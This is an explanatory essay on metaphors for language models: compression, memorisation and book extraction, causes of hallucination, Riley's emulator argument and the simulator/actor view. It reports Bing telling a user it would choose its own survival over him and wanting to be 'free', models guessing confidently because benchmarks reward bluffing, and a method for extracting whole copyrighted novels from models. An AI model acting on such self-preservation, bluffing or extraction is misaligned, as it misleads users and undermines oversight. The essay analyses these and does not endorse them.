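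Delétang and colleagues used a trained model to compress text they gave it, and their method recovers every byte. Chiang's JPEG analogy is about the model's weights, and no general procedure turns those back into the training text. So the mathematics shows that a good predictor must capture regularities in text, but not how much of the original wording the weights retain.

The compression analogy also leaves open what kind of regularities a model stores. Chiang points out that the best way to compress a file of a million sums would be to work out the rules of arithmetic and store a calculator program. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter has offered a prize since 2006 for compressing a file of Wikipedia text, because he believes that compressing it as far as possible requires understanding it. Chiang doubted that language models had reached such understanding. GPT-3 got only about 10 per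 cent of five-digit sums right, and its mistakes suggested that it didn't carry the 1. That evidence is out of date, now that models solve competition mathematics, but Chiang's argument about the calculator still holds.

### The room in the weights

A short calculation shows how tightly a model has to pack its training text. In an October 2025 interview, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel discussed it with Karpathy, an AI researcher who worked at OpenAI in its early years. Meta trained the 70-billion-weight version of Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens. At 16 bits per weight, that leaves

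70 billion × 16 bits ÷ 15 trillion tokens ≈ 0.07 bits per token

Chinchilla's result gives a rough estimate of how much space the training text would need. Compressing text to 8.3 per cent of its original size means using 0.66 bits per byte, or nearly 3 bits for a four-character token. At that rate, Llama 3's weights could hold less than a thirtieth of its training text, even if they stored nothing else.

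Patel compared this with the context window, where the software stores intermediate results so that the model doesn't have to recompute them. In this model they take up about 320 kilobytes per token, some 35 million times as much as 0.07 bits. Karpathy replied that a model has only a "hazy recollection" of its training data, while the context window is more like working memory. He said a model asked about a book will often give a roughly correct account, but it answers much better with the full chapter in its context window.

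The ratio exaggerates the contrast. Choosing one token from a vocabulary of 100,000 conveys at most 17 bits, so very little of the 320 kilobytes can come from the token itself. Most of it is what the network has computed about the token from the surrounding text, using its weights. Karpathy's practical advice doesn't depend on the ratio, though, and it addresses Chiang's closing question about what use a blurry JPEG is when you still have the original. A product with a search tool can put the original into the context window for the model to work from.

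### An uneven blur

The figure of 0.07 assumes that every bit of every weight can store something. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured how much small models store in practice. They trained them on sequences of 64 tokens, each drawn at random from 2,048 possibilities. Random text has no patterns, so a model can lower its loss on such text only by memorising it. Each token carries 11 bits (2,048 is 2 to the power of 11) and each sequence 704. After training, the researchers calculated how many bits the data would take up if the trained model compressed it, and counted the saving:

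bits memorised = bits in the data − bits needed with the model's help

As the amount of data increased, the total rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per weight. Doubling the precision from 16 to 32 bits per weight raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83. At 3.6 bits per weight, the larger Llama 3 would have about 0.017 bits for each training token, a quarter of Patel's figure.

The number varies between studies. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports about 0.8 bits per weight from a similar experiment with random labels, and *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) gives a range of 2 to 4 bits from earlier work. By any of these estimates, the web as a whole is far too big to fit in a model's weights.

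Morris and colleagues then switched to ordinary web text. Their models memorised examples until they ran out of capacity, and only then began to get better at predicting text they had not seen. One possible explanation is that a full model has to share storage between examples, which favours general patterns. With the largest datasets, the models completed passages from their training text no more often than new passages, so those completions came from good prediction rather than memory. But Morris and colleagues had carefully removed duplicate text, which is common on the web.

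Books are useful for studying the effect of duplicates because people copy and quote popular ones across the web. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) tested 14 models with publicly downloadable weights on 200 books. They gave a model 50 tokens from a book and calculated the probability that it would produce the next 50 exactly. They repeated this every ten characters until the end of the book.

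A model that gave every correct token a probability of 90 per cent would produce a whole 50-token passage only about once in 200 attempts, since 0.9⁵⁰ is about 0.005. Cooper and colleagues counted a passage as memorised if its probability was at least 0.1 per cent. To check that a model couldn't reach this threshold by guessing well, they also tested books published after the models were trained. In one of these books, every passage except the copyright notice and popular quotations had a probability less than a trillionth of the threshold.

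Most of the models had memorised little or nothing of most of the books. Llama 3.1 70B, which had memorised the most, could reproduce only about 0.6 per cent of passages drawn at random from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 books. But it had memorised almost all of George Orwell's *1984* and the first Harry Potter novel. The table compares Harry Potter with *Sandman Slim*, a novel by Richard Kadrey, one of the writers who sued Meta. It shows how much of each book lies in passages that a model would reproduce with at least the given probability.

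| Model | Harry Potter, 1% or more | Harry Potter, 50% or more | *Sandman Slim*, 1% or more |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90.9% | 43.3% | 0.4% |
| Llama 1 65B | 25.5% | 4.4% | 0.3% |
| Pythia 12B | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.3% |

Cooper and colleagues went on to extract the whole Harry Potter novel. They gave Llama 3.1 70B the opening "Mr. and Mrs. D", used software to search for the most probable continuation, and inserted a chapter heading whenever the model would have stopped. The result scored 0.992 for similarity to the book, where 1 is a perfect match. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) also reports extracting four whole books, nearly word for word, from a commercial model, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

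Chiang wrote that anyone looking for an exact sequence in ChatGPT won't find it. That is a good rule for an average web page but wrong for some famous books. A JPEG is blurry more or less all over, whereas a language model can keep one novel almost intact and hardly a sentence of another. Repetition explains part of this, since models from several companies have memorised the same much-quoted passages of Toni Morrison's *Beloved*. Training choices also matter. Llama 3.1 70B had memorised about 49 per cent of *The Alchemist*, and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, which is about the same size, only 6 per cent. (Courts have begun to decide whether a model that contains a novel in this form is legally a copy of it.)

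### Why models give false answers

People usually call a model's false statements "hallucinations". *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) quotes a dictionary definition, "a plausible but false or misleading response generated by an artificial intelligence algorithm". The word suggests a fault of perception, but a model that invents a book title hasn't misperceived anything.

In *ChatGPT is bullshit*, the philosophers Hicks, Humphries and Slater (2024) prefer the word "bullshit", which they take from Harry Frankfurt. He held that a liar misrepresents the facts while a bullshitter misrepresents what he is up to. A Language Log post about the paper, also titled *ChatGPT is bullshit*, quotes Frankfurt to point out that bullshit need not be false. Hicks and colleagues argue that language models produce text that looks truthful without any concern for truth. They distinguish a weaker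 sense of the word, which requires only this indifference, from a stronger one, which requires an intention to mislead the audience about the speaker's aims. They are confident only about the weaker sense, and in a published *Correction* (2024) they confirm that they are "not confident" that chatbots have any intentions at all.

The word is a useful warning because it applies to a model's true statements as well as its false ones, but for the same reason it doesn't help readers predict which statements will be false. It also fits poorly with evidence that models carry information about their own reliability. Before reinforcement learning, the probabilities GPT-4 assigned to its answers on multiple-choice questions closely matched how often those answers were right. A model can have internal states that track whether its answers are true even if it has no concern for truth.

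In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues trace false answers to two stages of training. They asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of them wrong, since his birthday is in the autumn.

Suppose that 20 per cent of the birthdays in a model's pretraining text appear there exactly once. Alan Turing devised a method that uses the share of items seen exactly once in a sample to estimate the chance that the next item will be new. So if questions about birthdays follow the same distribution as the text, about a fifth of them will concern people whose birthday the model has never seen. The model can't work out these birthdays from a pattern, but a base model trained to match the text will usually name a date anyway, with a 1 in 365 chance of being right. Kalai and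 colleagues prove that, with some small corrections, such a model will get at least a fifth of the questions wrong.

Chiang's explanation doesn't fit these birthdays, because they were never in the training text. His photocopier lost numbers that were on the original plan, whereas even a model with unlimited storage would get the birthdays wrong. The explanation works better for a fact that did appear in the training text, perhaps once or twice, but was stored too weakly for the model to reproduce. Other mistakes don't involve stored facts. When Kalai and colleagues asked how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials, although the word was in the question. The model receives the word as a few tokens, not as letters. DeepSeek-R1, trained to write out its reasoning, spelled the word letter by letter and counted one D.

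Post-training could teach a model to admit ignorance, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that is 10 per cent sure of a date scores 0.1 on average by guessing and 0 by admitting it doesn't know. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) adds that training on human ratings can reward confident answers whether or not they are correct.

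Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence threshold *t* in each question and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. With a threshold of 0.9, a wrong answer loses 9 points. A model that is 80 per cent sure would expect 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1 point from answering, so it should abstain. A model that is 95 per cent sure would expect 0.5 points, so it should answer.

The researchers' comparison with a student who bluffs in an exam makes their account similar to that of Hicks and colleagues, since the student cares about the mark and not the truth. But they attribute the problem to a marking scheme, which people can change. The researchers also deny that hallucination is inevitable, because a program could answer from a database of known facts and say "I don't know" to everything else. Three of the four worked at OpenAI, and blaming public benchmarks is convenient for a developer,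 which can reward honest uncertainty in its own training however leaderboards are scored. The argument about birthdays doesn't depend on blaming benchmarks, and it is the best reason not to treat every false answer as damage from compression.

### Training on a model's own output

Repeatedly saving a JPEG degrades the image. By the same reasoning, Chiang predicted that OpenAI would try to keep ChatGPT's text out of GPT-4's training data. He wrote that the comparison with lossy compression would no longer apply if models began to write text good enough to train new models.

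Post-training now often uses such text, from other models and from a model's own successful attempts at problems, so the analogy fails Chiang's test for at least that part of training. This can work because a checking program adds information. Saving a photo again can't restore detail, but if a model writes a thousand solutions to a problem and a program discards the wrong ones, the remaining solutions are better than the model's average output. Chiang's worry still makes sense for unchecked text, since each generation of models can inherit the mistakes of the last.

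### Libraries, markets and bureaucracies

The blurry JPEG analogy treats the web as a picture, although people wrote most of it for one another. Henry Farrell, Alison Gopnik, Cosma Shalizi and James Evans focus on those people in *Large AI Models Are Cultural and Social Technologies*, a 2025 article in Science. Farrell and his colleagues class large models with libraries, markets and bureaucracies, as technologies that let people use information that others have gathered. They think it is a mistake to regard the models primarily as intelligent agents.

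Compression is a normal part of such technologies. A market price condenses what many buyers and sellers know about a product into one number, and a tax office condenses a family's circumstances into a few boxes on a form. Both discard nearly everything, and societies depend on them. On this view, what a model loses and who is harmed by the loss matter more than the fact that it loses information. Unlike the JPEG analogy, this view raises the questions people ask about a public library or a statistics office, such as who chose the collection, whose knowledge is missing and whether the people who supplied it get anything in return.

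The library describes how a model stores text less well than the compressed copy does. A library keeps each book whole and under its author's name, so a reader who doubts a sentence can find the page, whereas a model merges its sources and most of its output carries no record of where it came from. A search tool that shows its sources makes some output traceable, but only by fetching documents from outside the weights. The library also has no counterpart to reinforcement learning, which can reward solutions that appear nowhere in the training text.

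The library comparison fits agents least well, because an agent can open a file, change it, run the tests and try again, and a library can't. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, use the term "agentic tool" for a system that pursues human-set goals with some autonomy, without assuming it has human-like intentions or moral responsibility. The term is consistent with Farrell and colleagues' warning against imagining a person inside the machine, but still describes a machine that acts.

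A bureaucracy is a better analogy for an AI agent than a library is, because a government office also takes actions, such as issuing permits and sending bills. But an office has officials who can explain a decision, correct it and lose their jobs over it, and it is unclear from the analogy who would have that responsibility when an agent deletes the wrong files.

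## The model as an emulator of language

Benjamin Riley founded Cognitive Resonance, a company that advises organisations on how generative AI works. In an essay for The Verge in November 2025, he wrote that language models "emulate the communicative function of language" but not the separate process of thinking. A thread about the essay on the technology forum Slashdot, *'AI Can't Think'*, drew 289 comments, and The Verge's *Large language mistake, legal edition* reports that a Michigan judge cited the essay about a week after it appeared.

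People who call a model autocomplete or a parrot usually start from how developers train it, while Riley starts from the human brain. He argues that neuroscientists have found language and thought to be different, and that AI companies are reproducing only language.

### Riley's argument

Landymore, in *Large Language Models Will Never Be Intelligent, Expert Says*, a news report on the essay, quotes its main claims. They fit together roughly like this:

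1. Language models are models of language, because training fits them to text.
2. In people, thinking is largely independent of language.
3. People use language mainly to share thoughts that they form by other means.
4. A model of language therefore captures the sharing and not the thinking, however good it gets.
5. So we have little reason to expect that bigger language models will match human intelligence.

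Riley's claim that a model captures only the sharing of thoughts depends on an assumption he doesn't defend, that a network trained on text learns to do only what the brain's language areas do. Without some such assumption, we can't infer anything about a network's limits from facts about brains.

He also states his conclusion in both a weaker and a stronger form. Sometimes he writes that we have "little reason to believe" that language modelling will produce intelligence like ours, which is a claim about the evidence. Elsewhere he writes that models do not think "no matter how many data centers we build", which means that they can't. The brain research could support the weaker claim and still be far from establishing the stronger one.

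### Language and thought in the brain

Riley relies on a 2024 article in Nature by the neuroscientist Evelina Fedorenko and the cognitive scientists Steven Piantadosi and Edward Gibson. *The Larger Language Mistake*, a rebuttal of Riley, quotes their conclusion that language "only reflects, rather than gives rise to" the sophistication of human thought.

Part of the evidence comes from brain scans, as *Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (Mahowald, Ivanova and colleagues, 2024) explains. Researchers scan a volunteer during a language task and an arithmetic task, and check whether the same areas become active. Reading, hearing or producing sentences activates the language network, a set of areas usually on the left side of the brain. Those areas do not respond to arithmetic, logic puzzles, computer code, music or facial expressions. Logic and mathematics use a different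 set, the multiple demand network, even when the problem is written in words. A third set, the theory of mind network, becomes active when people work out what someone else believes or wants.

A brain scan shows which areas are active during a task, but not whether the task needs them. To find that out, researchers study people with brain damage. People with global aphasia, usually after a stroke, lose almost all language except a few words. Some can still play chess, do sums, reason about cause and effect and handle complicated social situations. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) cites newer work suggesting that logical reasoning can also survive aphasia. Conversely, people with semantic dementia can still speak, but they may no longer know that pumpkins are usually orange, even when they see a picture of one.

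Evidence from stroke patients is strong for adults but weaker for how people acquire their abilities, because someone who has a stroke at 60 has already had decades of language. Mahowald and colleagues point out that babies learn new categories more easily when they hear a label for them, and that children who get access to language late also develop social reasoning late. *How important is language for human-like intelligence?*, a 2025 paper, cites research on impaired reasoning in people with aphasia or delayed language, and on how spatial words help children think about space. Language may help to build abilities that later work without it. Since pretraining builds a network from scratch, evidence from children seems at least as relevant to it as evidence from stroke patients.

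### Formal and functional competence

Mahowald and colleagues use the brain research to separate two skills. Formal linguistic competence is knowledge of a language's rules and patterns. This knowledge lets an English speaker tell that "blick" could be an English word and "bnick" could not, and that "a beautiful five days in New York" is fine although "a days" is wrong. Functional linguistic competence is the ability to use language to do things in the world, which also requires reasoning, factual knowledge, a grasp of the situation and some understanding of other people.

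They agree with Riley that it's a mistake to assume that anything good with language must be good at thinking. They also warn against assuming that a model that thinks badly must be a bad model of language. A chatbot that gets a sum wrong may still have learned English, since the language network in a human brain can't do sums either.

In 2024 language models were much better at grammar than at reasoning. One small model, trained on about as many words as a child might hear, scored 86 per cent on a test of English grammar on which people score 89. Other models could handle very rare constructions, such as "Surprising though I know it may be", a type found only 58 times in 7 billion sentences. But GPT-4 was reliable at arithmetic only with small numbers. Models could also tell whether a sentence like "the better the syntax, the better the semantics" was well formed, yet when told that the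 syntax was better, they struggled to conclude that the semantics was better too.

Mahowald and colleagues concluded that predicting the next word seems to be enough for formal competence but not for functional competence. That sounds like Riley's conclusion, but they also say they don't think functional competence is out of reach for models based on language. People write down a great deal of what they know and how they reason, so a model could learn much of it from text. Fedorenko co-wrote that paper. Piantadosi, her co-author on the Nature article, has argued that models can learn the meaning of some words from text alone. Two of the three scientists whose review Riley relies on therefore reject, or at least don't share, the assumption behind his argument.

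The arithmetic failures are now out of date, partly because developers have trained models using reinforcement learning with automatic checks. This training doesn't fit Riley's picture of a system that only models text, but he could fairly reply that developers needed something besides language modelling, which is close to what he said.

### Whether a network trained on text learns only language

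*The Larger Language Mistake* addresses the missing assumption. Two systems in the brain can be separate and still contain overlapping information, and sentences carry traces of the reasoning that produced them. If language reflects thought, as Fedorenko and her co-authors write, a system that learns enough about language may also learn something about thought. The network that learned to represent an Othello board from lists of moves is a small example.

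This shows that a text-trained network could learn to reason. Finding out whether any do requires looking inside them. Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) did this for six models with 24 to 123 billion weights in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*. They prepared 46 kinds of short task in four domains: language, formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and code), physical reasoning and social reasoning. The items came in pairs with different correct answers, such as "86 + 15" and "86 + 16".

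The researchers estimated how much each neuron (a small computing unit in the network) contributed to the difference between the two answers. They kept the most important 0.1 per cent for each task. Two tasks in the same domain shared 12.9 per cent of these neurons on average, and two tasks in different domains shared 3.0 per cent.

Next they disrupted those neurons by replacing their activity with what it would have been on the other item of the pair, then measured how much worse the model became at other tasks.

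| Neurons disrupted | Drop in accuracy on other tasks in the same domain | Drop in accuracy in the other domains |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Language | 20.4% | under 0.5% |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0% | 3.0% |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0% | 4.1% |
| Social reasoning | 7.9% | 2.0% |

When Han and colleagues disrupted the language neurons, the models made grammatical mistakes but mostly kept reasoning correctly, which resembles aphasia. When they disrupted the neurons for physical reasoning, the models wrote fluent sentences with wrong conclusions. GPT-2, which couldn't do the reasoning tasks, separated language from everything else but didn't separate the three kinds of reasoning from each other. The separation between kinds of reasoning in the other models therefore doesn't come simply from the vocabulary of the tasks.

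Riley wrote that if you take language away from a language model, "you are left with literally nothing at all." *The Larger Language Mistake* calls this a tautology, because a brain without neural activity is left with nothing either. If taking language away instead means damaging the part of the model that handles grammar, Han and colleagues' experiment shows that what remains can still do much of the reasoning.

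The experiment used only short tasks that a model could answer in one step. Many of these tasks have never been tested on people in a brain scanner, so matching them to brain networks involves some guesswork. All six models had also been through post-training, although earlier studies suggest that this leaves most of the mechanisms learned in pretraining intact. Separate neurons for physics problems also don't prove that a model thinks. But the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that a network trained mainly on text acquires only the abilities of the brain's language network.

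*LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules* (2025) reports that some language models matched people's behaviour in learning logical rules more closely than programs with built-in logic did. Someone who agrees with Riley might be unmoved by this evidence, because a good emulator would also match people's behaviour.

### Riley's reply to his critics

*The Larger Language Mistake* describes a post in which Riley answered critics. To those who say that written language encodes thought, he replied with the philosopher Michael Polanyi's idea of tacit knowledge, which covers things people can do but can't easily explain, such as riding a bicycle or playing an instrument. He argued that a model will miss this knowledge however much text it learns from.

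*The Larger Language Mistake* replies that a detailed enough description would let a reader infer what riding a bicycle involves. That may be true, but the reader still wouldn't be able to ride one. Riley's point is a good one for physical skills, but it is much less useful against a model that does mathematics or writes code, since people have written down more of those subjects than of almost anything else they do. If tacit knowledge is the main obstacle, models should be best at well-documented subjects and worst at skills people learn by doing, which is a more modest claim than saying models don't think.

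He added that intelligence is a fuzzy concept, so the human brain is the best standard we have for judging AI, and that it would be odd to ignore the brain when engineers took the idea of neural networks from it. The brain is a sensible source of hypotheses, but using it as the standard for whether anything else thinks settles by definition a question that Riley wanted to settle with evidence.

The argument that AI thinks also depends on how thinking is defined. Newport's *When it Comes to AI* describes a New Yorker essay by James Somers, "The Case That A.I. Is Thinking", which defines thinking as using a compressed model of the world to predict what will happen. A network that predicts well can meet that definition fairly easily. Riley and Somers could therefore agree on the result of every experiment and still disagree about what counts as thinking.

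### Three meanings of "emulate"

"Emulate" means different things in computing, statistics and everyday English, and each meaning leads to a different expectation of how a model will handle inputs that were not in its training data.

In computing, an emulator is a program that makes one machine behave enough like another to run the other's software. An emulator for an old games console can run a game written tomorrow, because it copies how the console carries out instructions and doesn't depend on any particular game. If language models were emulators of this kind, they would handle new problems no worse than familiar ones, and would fail only where they had copied the rules incorrectly.

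In statistics, an emulator is a cheap approximation to an expensive simulation. Suppose a flood simulation takes a week to run. Before running it, engineers expect a river to rise by 3 metres, give or take 1. They run it once, for 50 millimetres of rain, and it gives 5 metres. To estimate the result for other amounts of rain, a common type of emulator assumes that similar inputs give similar outputs. It might give results for two amounts of rain a correlation of

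r = e^(−d²/2)

where *d* is the difference between the two amounts, in units of 10 millimetres. The estimate is then 3 + 2*r* metres, with a standard deviation of √(1 − *r*²). All these numbers are invented.

| Rain | Estimated rise | Standard deviation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50 mm | 5.0 m | 0 |
| 55 mm | 4.8 m | 0.5 m |
| 80 mm | 3.0 m | 1.0 m |

The emulator predicts well close to the run. At 80 millimetres it has returned to the engineers' first guess, so it predicts that more rain will produce a smaller flood. But its uncertainty has also returned to its level before the run, which signals that the prediction may be poor. An emulator like this should be good near its training examples and poor far from them, and a well-made one reports more uncertainty where its predictions are poor.

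In everyday English, to emulate someone is to try to match them by imitation, which seems to be what Riley means. This sense of the word gives the vaguest prediction, because an imitator may copy only surface features or may also acquire the underlying skill. A cook who emulates a great chef, for example, may end up cooking very well.

The statistical meaning of "emulator" describes pretraining best. Human writers are the slow process, their text is a sample of its output, and the network is a faster approximation fitted to that sample. The match is imperfect because engineers choose and know the inputs to a simulation, whereas a network's training data contains what people wrote but not what they saw or knew when they wrote it. It is also not obvious what "near" means for text, because a question can use familiar words but need an unfamiliar argument.

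Even so, the statistical meaning of "emulator" predicts many of the failures that Mahowald and colleagues describe. Researchers had claimed that models could pass tests of theory of mind, in which someone moves an object while another person is out of the room. When other researchers changed the story so that the absent person was told about the move, the models did worse than chance. The wording had changed only slightly, but the new story was very different from the familiar examples.

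Grammar looks more like the computing case. Models make verbs agree with their subjects even in nonsense such as "The colorless green ideas I ate with the chair sleep", which is unlikely to resemble much in their training text. They seem to have learned a rule that applies regardless of a sentence's content. So one model can behave like a console emulator for grammar and a flood emulator for reasoning, and the boundary between them has moved as training has changed.

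A language model can imitate the host of a hangman game without doing what a host does. In one Slashdot reader's game, GPT-5 offered a five-letter word, accepted some guesses and rejected others, and eventually revealed that the word was "wailm". Such a conversation contains no secret word unless the model writes one down where the player can't see it. Otherwise, each reply only has to fit the earlier ones. This is a single anecdote, and a hidden note would probably fix the problem.

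### Emulating and simulating

People often use "simulate" and "emulate" interchangeably, but the difference matters to Riley's argument. A simulation represents how something works so that people can study it or predict what it will do. An emulator takes the place of the original. A simulated storm makes nobody wet, as one Slashdot reader pointed out, whereas an emulated pocket calculator gives real answers to real sums. The same reader added that a model's words are real words. (Some researchers call models simulators instead, with the people and characters in a text as the things simulated.)

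Saying that a model "only emulates" thinking therefore doesn't settle whether it thinks. If thinking is like a storm, the emulation may lack something essential. If it's like arithmetic, a good enough emulation of thinking is thinking. Some parts of thinking may well be like a storm and others like arithmetic. For example, a proof is valid whoever or whatever produced it, but an emulated apology might not be an apology.

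In *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, Salvaggio (2026) raises a different objection to judging a model by its output, in reply to a commentary in Nature which argued that models already have general intelligence because they do well enough across many subjects. He argues that engineers design language models to produce the signs by which people recognise intelligence, so it is circular to use those signs as evidence of it. He is surely right about tests that consist of a conversation, but his objection is weaker when the output can be checked without any opinion about its author, as in mathematics.

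### Whether models can go beyond existing ideas

Riley's essay ends by predicting that a language model might "remix and recycle our knowledge in interesting ways" but will stay limited to the vocabulary of its training text, as "a dead-metaphor machine". He draws on Thomas Kuhn, who argued that science sometimes changes by replacing its basic framework, and on the philosopher Richard Rorty, who thought that people invent new metaphors when the old ones stop satisfying them. Riley expects neither from a language model, because it has no reason to be dissatisfied with its data.

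Landymore also cites a study by David Cropley, a professor of engineering innovation, who used a mathematical formula to argue that language models can never be more creative than an average person. Cropley argues that because the models work with probabilities, their output turns to nonsense once it becomes unusual enough.

That seems to overlook two things about how people now use models. First, an idea that is very unlikely as an immediate answer may become likely after several pages of working, because the model continues from that working. Second, people can run a model many times. If one attempt in a thousand produces the crucial step of a proof, 5,000 independent attempts have a more than 99 per cent chance of producing it at least once. Someone still has to recognise a successful attempt, which is easier in mathematics than in poetry.

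Open problems in mathematics are a good test of the claim because there is no solution the model could have memorised. Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician, left hundreds of them. Nautilus' *Looking for Signs of Intelligence in Chatbots* (2026) reports that Liam Price, a 23-year-old amateur, used ChatGPT to solve Erdős Problem #1196, which had been open for about 60 years. The problem concerns primitive sets, which are sets of whole numbers in which no number divides another, such as 4, 6 and 9. ChatGPT came up with the main idea of the proof, and leading mathematicians checked it. Nautilus describes the problem as one of many decades-old problems that language models have solved in recent months.

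This proof counts heavily against Cropley, who said that a skilled writer, artist or designer can occasionally produce something original and effective but that a language model "never will". It also contradicts the simplest reading of Riley, that a model can only repeat what people have already worked out. Riley could say that the proof recombined known techniques, and it very likely did, but so do most proofs by people. *The Larger Language Mistake* makes a similar point about Einstein, who drew on Ernst Mach, James Clerk Maxwell and Hendrik Lorentz, among others. If every new result made from old parts counts as a remix, the claim that models only remix can't be wrong, but it also doesn't distinguish them from scientists.

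The result doesn't test Riley's stronger claim, about new frameworks. Erdős had chosen the question and stated it in existing terms, Price decided to give it to the model, and mathematicians judged the answer. The model didn't have to identify shortcomings in the existing concepts and propose better ones. Solved problems also make the news while failed attempts seldom do, so individual successes are weak evidence of how often a model would solve a problem picked at random.

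Other tests gave less favourable results. In the same Nautilus article, Hector Zenil of King's College London describes how his team tested leading models on finding the pattern behind a sequence and using it to predict or generate more. Some newer models did worse than older ones. Zenil's standard is very high, since he defines superintelligence as flawless abstraction and prediction wherever prediction is possible, and people would fail it too. But a decline between generations is evidence against taking the mathematical results as a sign of steady, all-round progress.

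In his reply to critics, Riley narrowed his position to the claim that "scaling up linguistic data will not be sufficient" to produce the all-knowing machines that AI companies promise. He may be right, but the claim may be hard to test. It is about models that learn from language alone, and developers have already added images, tools and rewards for correct answers to their models' training.

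## The model as a simulator or an actor

People who compare a language model to a simulator or an actor separate the model from the character whose words it produces. On this view, when a chatbot produces a threat, the threat comes from the character, not the model, just as a novelist can write a murderer's lines without being a murderer. Researchers can test this view, because if replies come from a character, training on a few odd replies should change that character and so affect its answers to unrelated questions.

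### The rule and the characters

The best-known version is *Simulators*, an essay posted on the forum LessWrong under the name janus in September 2022, shortly before ChatGPT came out. Writers on AI risk had usually sorted future systems into types. Scott Alexander describes three of them in his summary of the essay for his newsletter, Astral Codex Ten. An agent pursues a goal, such as stopping global warming, without further help. A genie carries out an order and waits for the next, and an oracle answers questions. Janus argued that GPT-3 was none of these. It would produce a plan if one fit the text so far, but would just as readily continue with a scene in which the plan failed.

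Janus compares the model to the laws of physics. The laws determine how any situation develops but have no aims, even though some of the things they govern, such as people, do. In the same way, the model supplies a rule for how text continues. Sampling applies this rule repeatedly, and the resulting text can contain characters with beliefs and aims. Janus calls the model the simulator and the characters simulacra.

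Janus thought people were wrong to decide that GPT-3 couldn't do a task after one prompt gave a poor answer, since another prompt might have produced a more capable character. Their mistake was like concluding that the laws of physics haven't mastered a course because one student failed the exam, when another student who obeys the same laws may pass.

On a rival view, the model is an agent that cares only about playing roles. Janus replies that such an agent would have reasons to steer conversations towards predictable text and to resist being switched off. Pretraining rewards neither behaviour, because the network assigns probabilities to the next token of a text that already exists, and its output never has consequences that training could reward. Janus therefore thinks that GPT-3 plays roles without an underlying agent that is playing them.

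### Twenty questions

*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023), which later appeared in *Nature*, developed the actor analogy. It describes a chatbot as playing a character who has beliefs and desires, so that people can use ordinary words such as "believes" and "wants" about chatbots without claiming that the model itself has beliefs or desires.

They add that a model is more like an improviser, who works out the character as the scene goes on, than like an actor, who studies a part before going on stage. They illustrate this with twenty questions, in which one player thinks of an object and the other tries to identify it by asking yes-or-no questions.

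Suppose a chatbot has agreed to think of an object. At the start, it would name an apple with probability 0.4, a cat with 0.3, a guitar with 0.2 and a kettle with 0.1 (invented numbers). The player asks whether the object is food, and the chatbot says no, which rules out the apple. It also says no when the player asks whether the object is an animal. Only the guitar and the kettle fit both answers, and rescaling their probabilities to add up to 1 gives 0.67 and 0.33. If the player now gives up, the chatbot will probably say "guitar". But if the player asks it to generate that reply again, it may say "kettle", which also fits everything it has said. A person who had picked an object at the start would have to give the same answer both times. (As in the hangman game, a hidden note would fix the object in advance.)

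Shanahan and colleagues think a chatbot's character is like the object in a game of twenty questions when the answerer hasn't chosen one in advance. Many characters fit the opening of a conversation, and each new line rules some out. A user can therefore lead the chatbot into a role its developers never intended. In February 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot told a user that it would probably choose its own survival over his. Stories about computers that turn on people to protect themselves are common in the training text, so a conversation that begins to resemble one is likely to continue like one.

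Regenerating a reply can also help show what kind of falsehood a chatbot has produced. If it is making something up, the details will change between attempts, as when DeepSeek-V3 gave three different dates for Adam Kalai's birthday. If it is playing an honest character with outdated information, the answer will stay much the same. For example, a model whose training ended before Argentina won the 2022 World Cup will keep naming France as champions. A character who lies on purpose may also be consistent within one conversation, but will tell different people different things. A dishonest car dealer, for example, would lie about a car's age only to a buyer who doesn't know it.

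### The monster behind the mask

A drawing made the idea of a model behind a character famous, but it also changed the claim. According to Know Your Meme, the Twitter user @TetraspaceWest posted it on 30 December 2022, in reply to someone who had written that humans couldn't accept the truth about GPT-3 and had modified it to be understandable. *Meme in AI*, a post to a linguistics mailing list, describes the drawing as two monsters, one labelled "GPT-3" and the other, wearing a small smiley-face mask, labelled "GPT-3 + RLHF". RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback, the part of post-training that uses human ratings.

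The monsters are shoggoths, from H. P. Lovecraft's 1936 novella *At the Mountains of Madness*. Goujon and Ricci's *Shoggoth with Smiley Face* explains that shoggoths are shapeless slaves that change form to suit the task, and that creating them brought down their makers' civilisation. In January 2023 the artist added colour to the drawing to mark Alexander's post about janus's essay *Simulators*, so the drawing and the essay were linked early on.

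The artist described the creature in the drawing as an incomprehensible horror, which is a claim about how little people understand the base model. But viewers can easily take the drawing to mean that the creature has aims of its own and wears the mask to hide them. Janus rejects this second claim, as do Shanahan and colleagues, who write that a base model has no authentic voice and is "role-play all the way down".

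The two views explain the same events differently. In an Economist passage quoted in Language Log's *A dangerous degree of accidental intelligence*, Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi describe how an early version of Bing told the journalist Kevin Roose that it wanted to be "free" and "alive". Someone who believes in the monster might say that the mask had slipped. For Shanahan and colleagues, Roose had met another character, no more real than the polite one. The first meaning of the drawing seems to have become more common since then. The RLHF Book, an online textbook, notes that the joke is now less about human feedback than about how little anyone understands these models.

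### What insecure code does to a character

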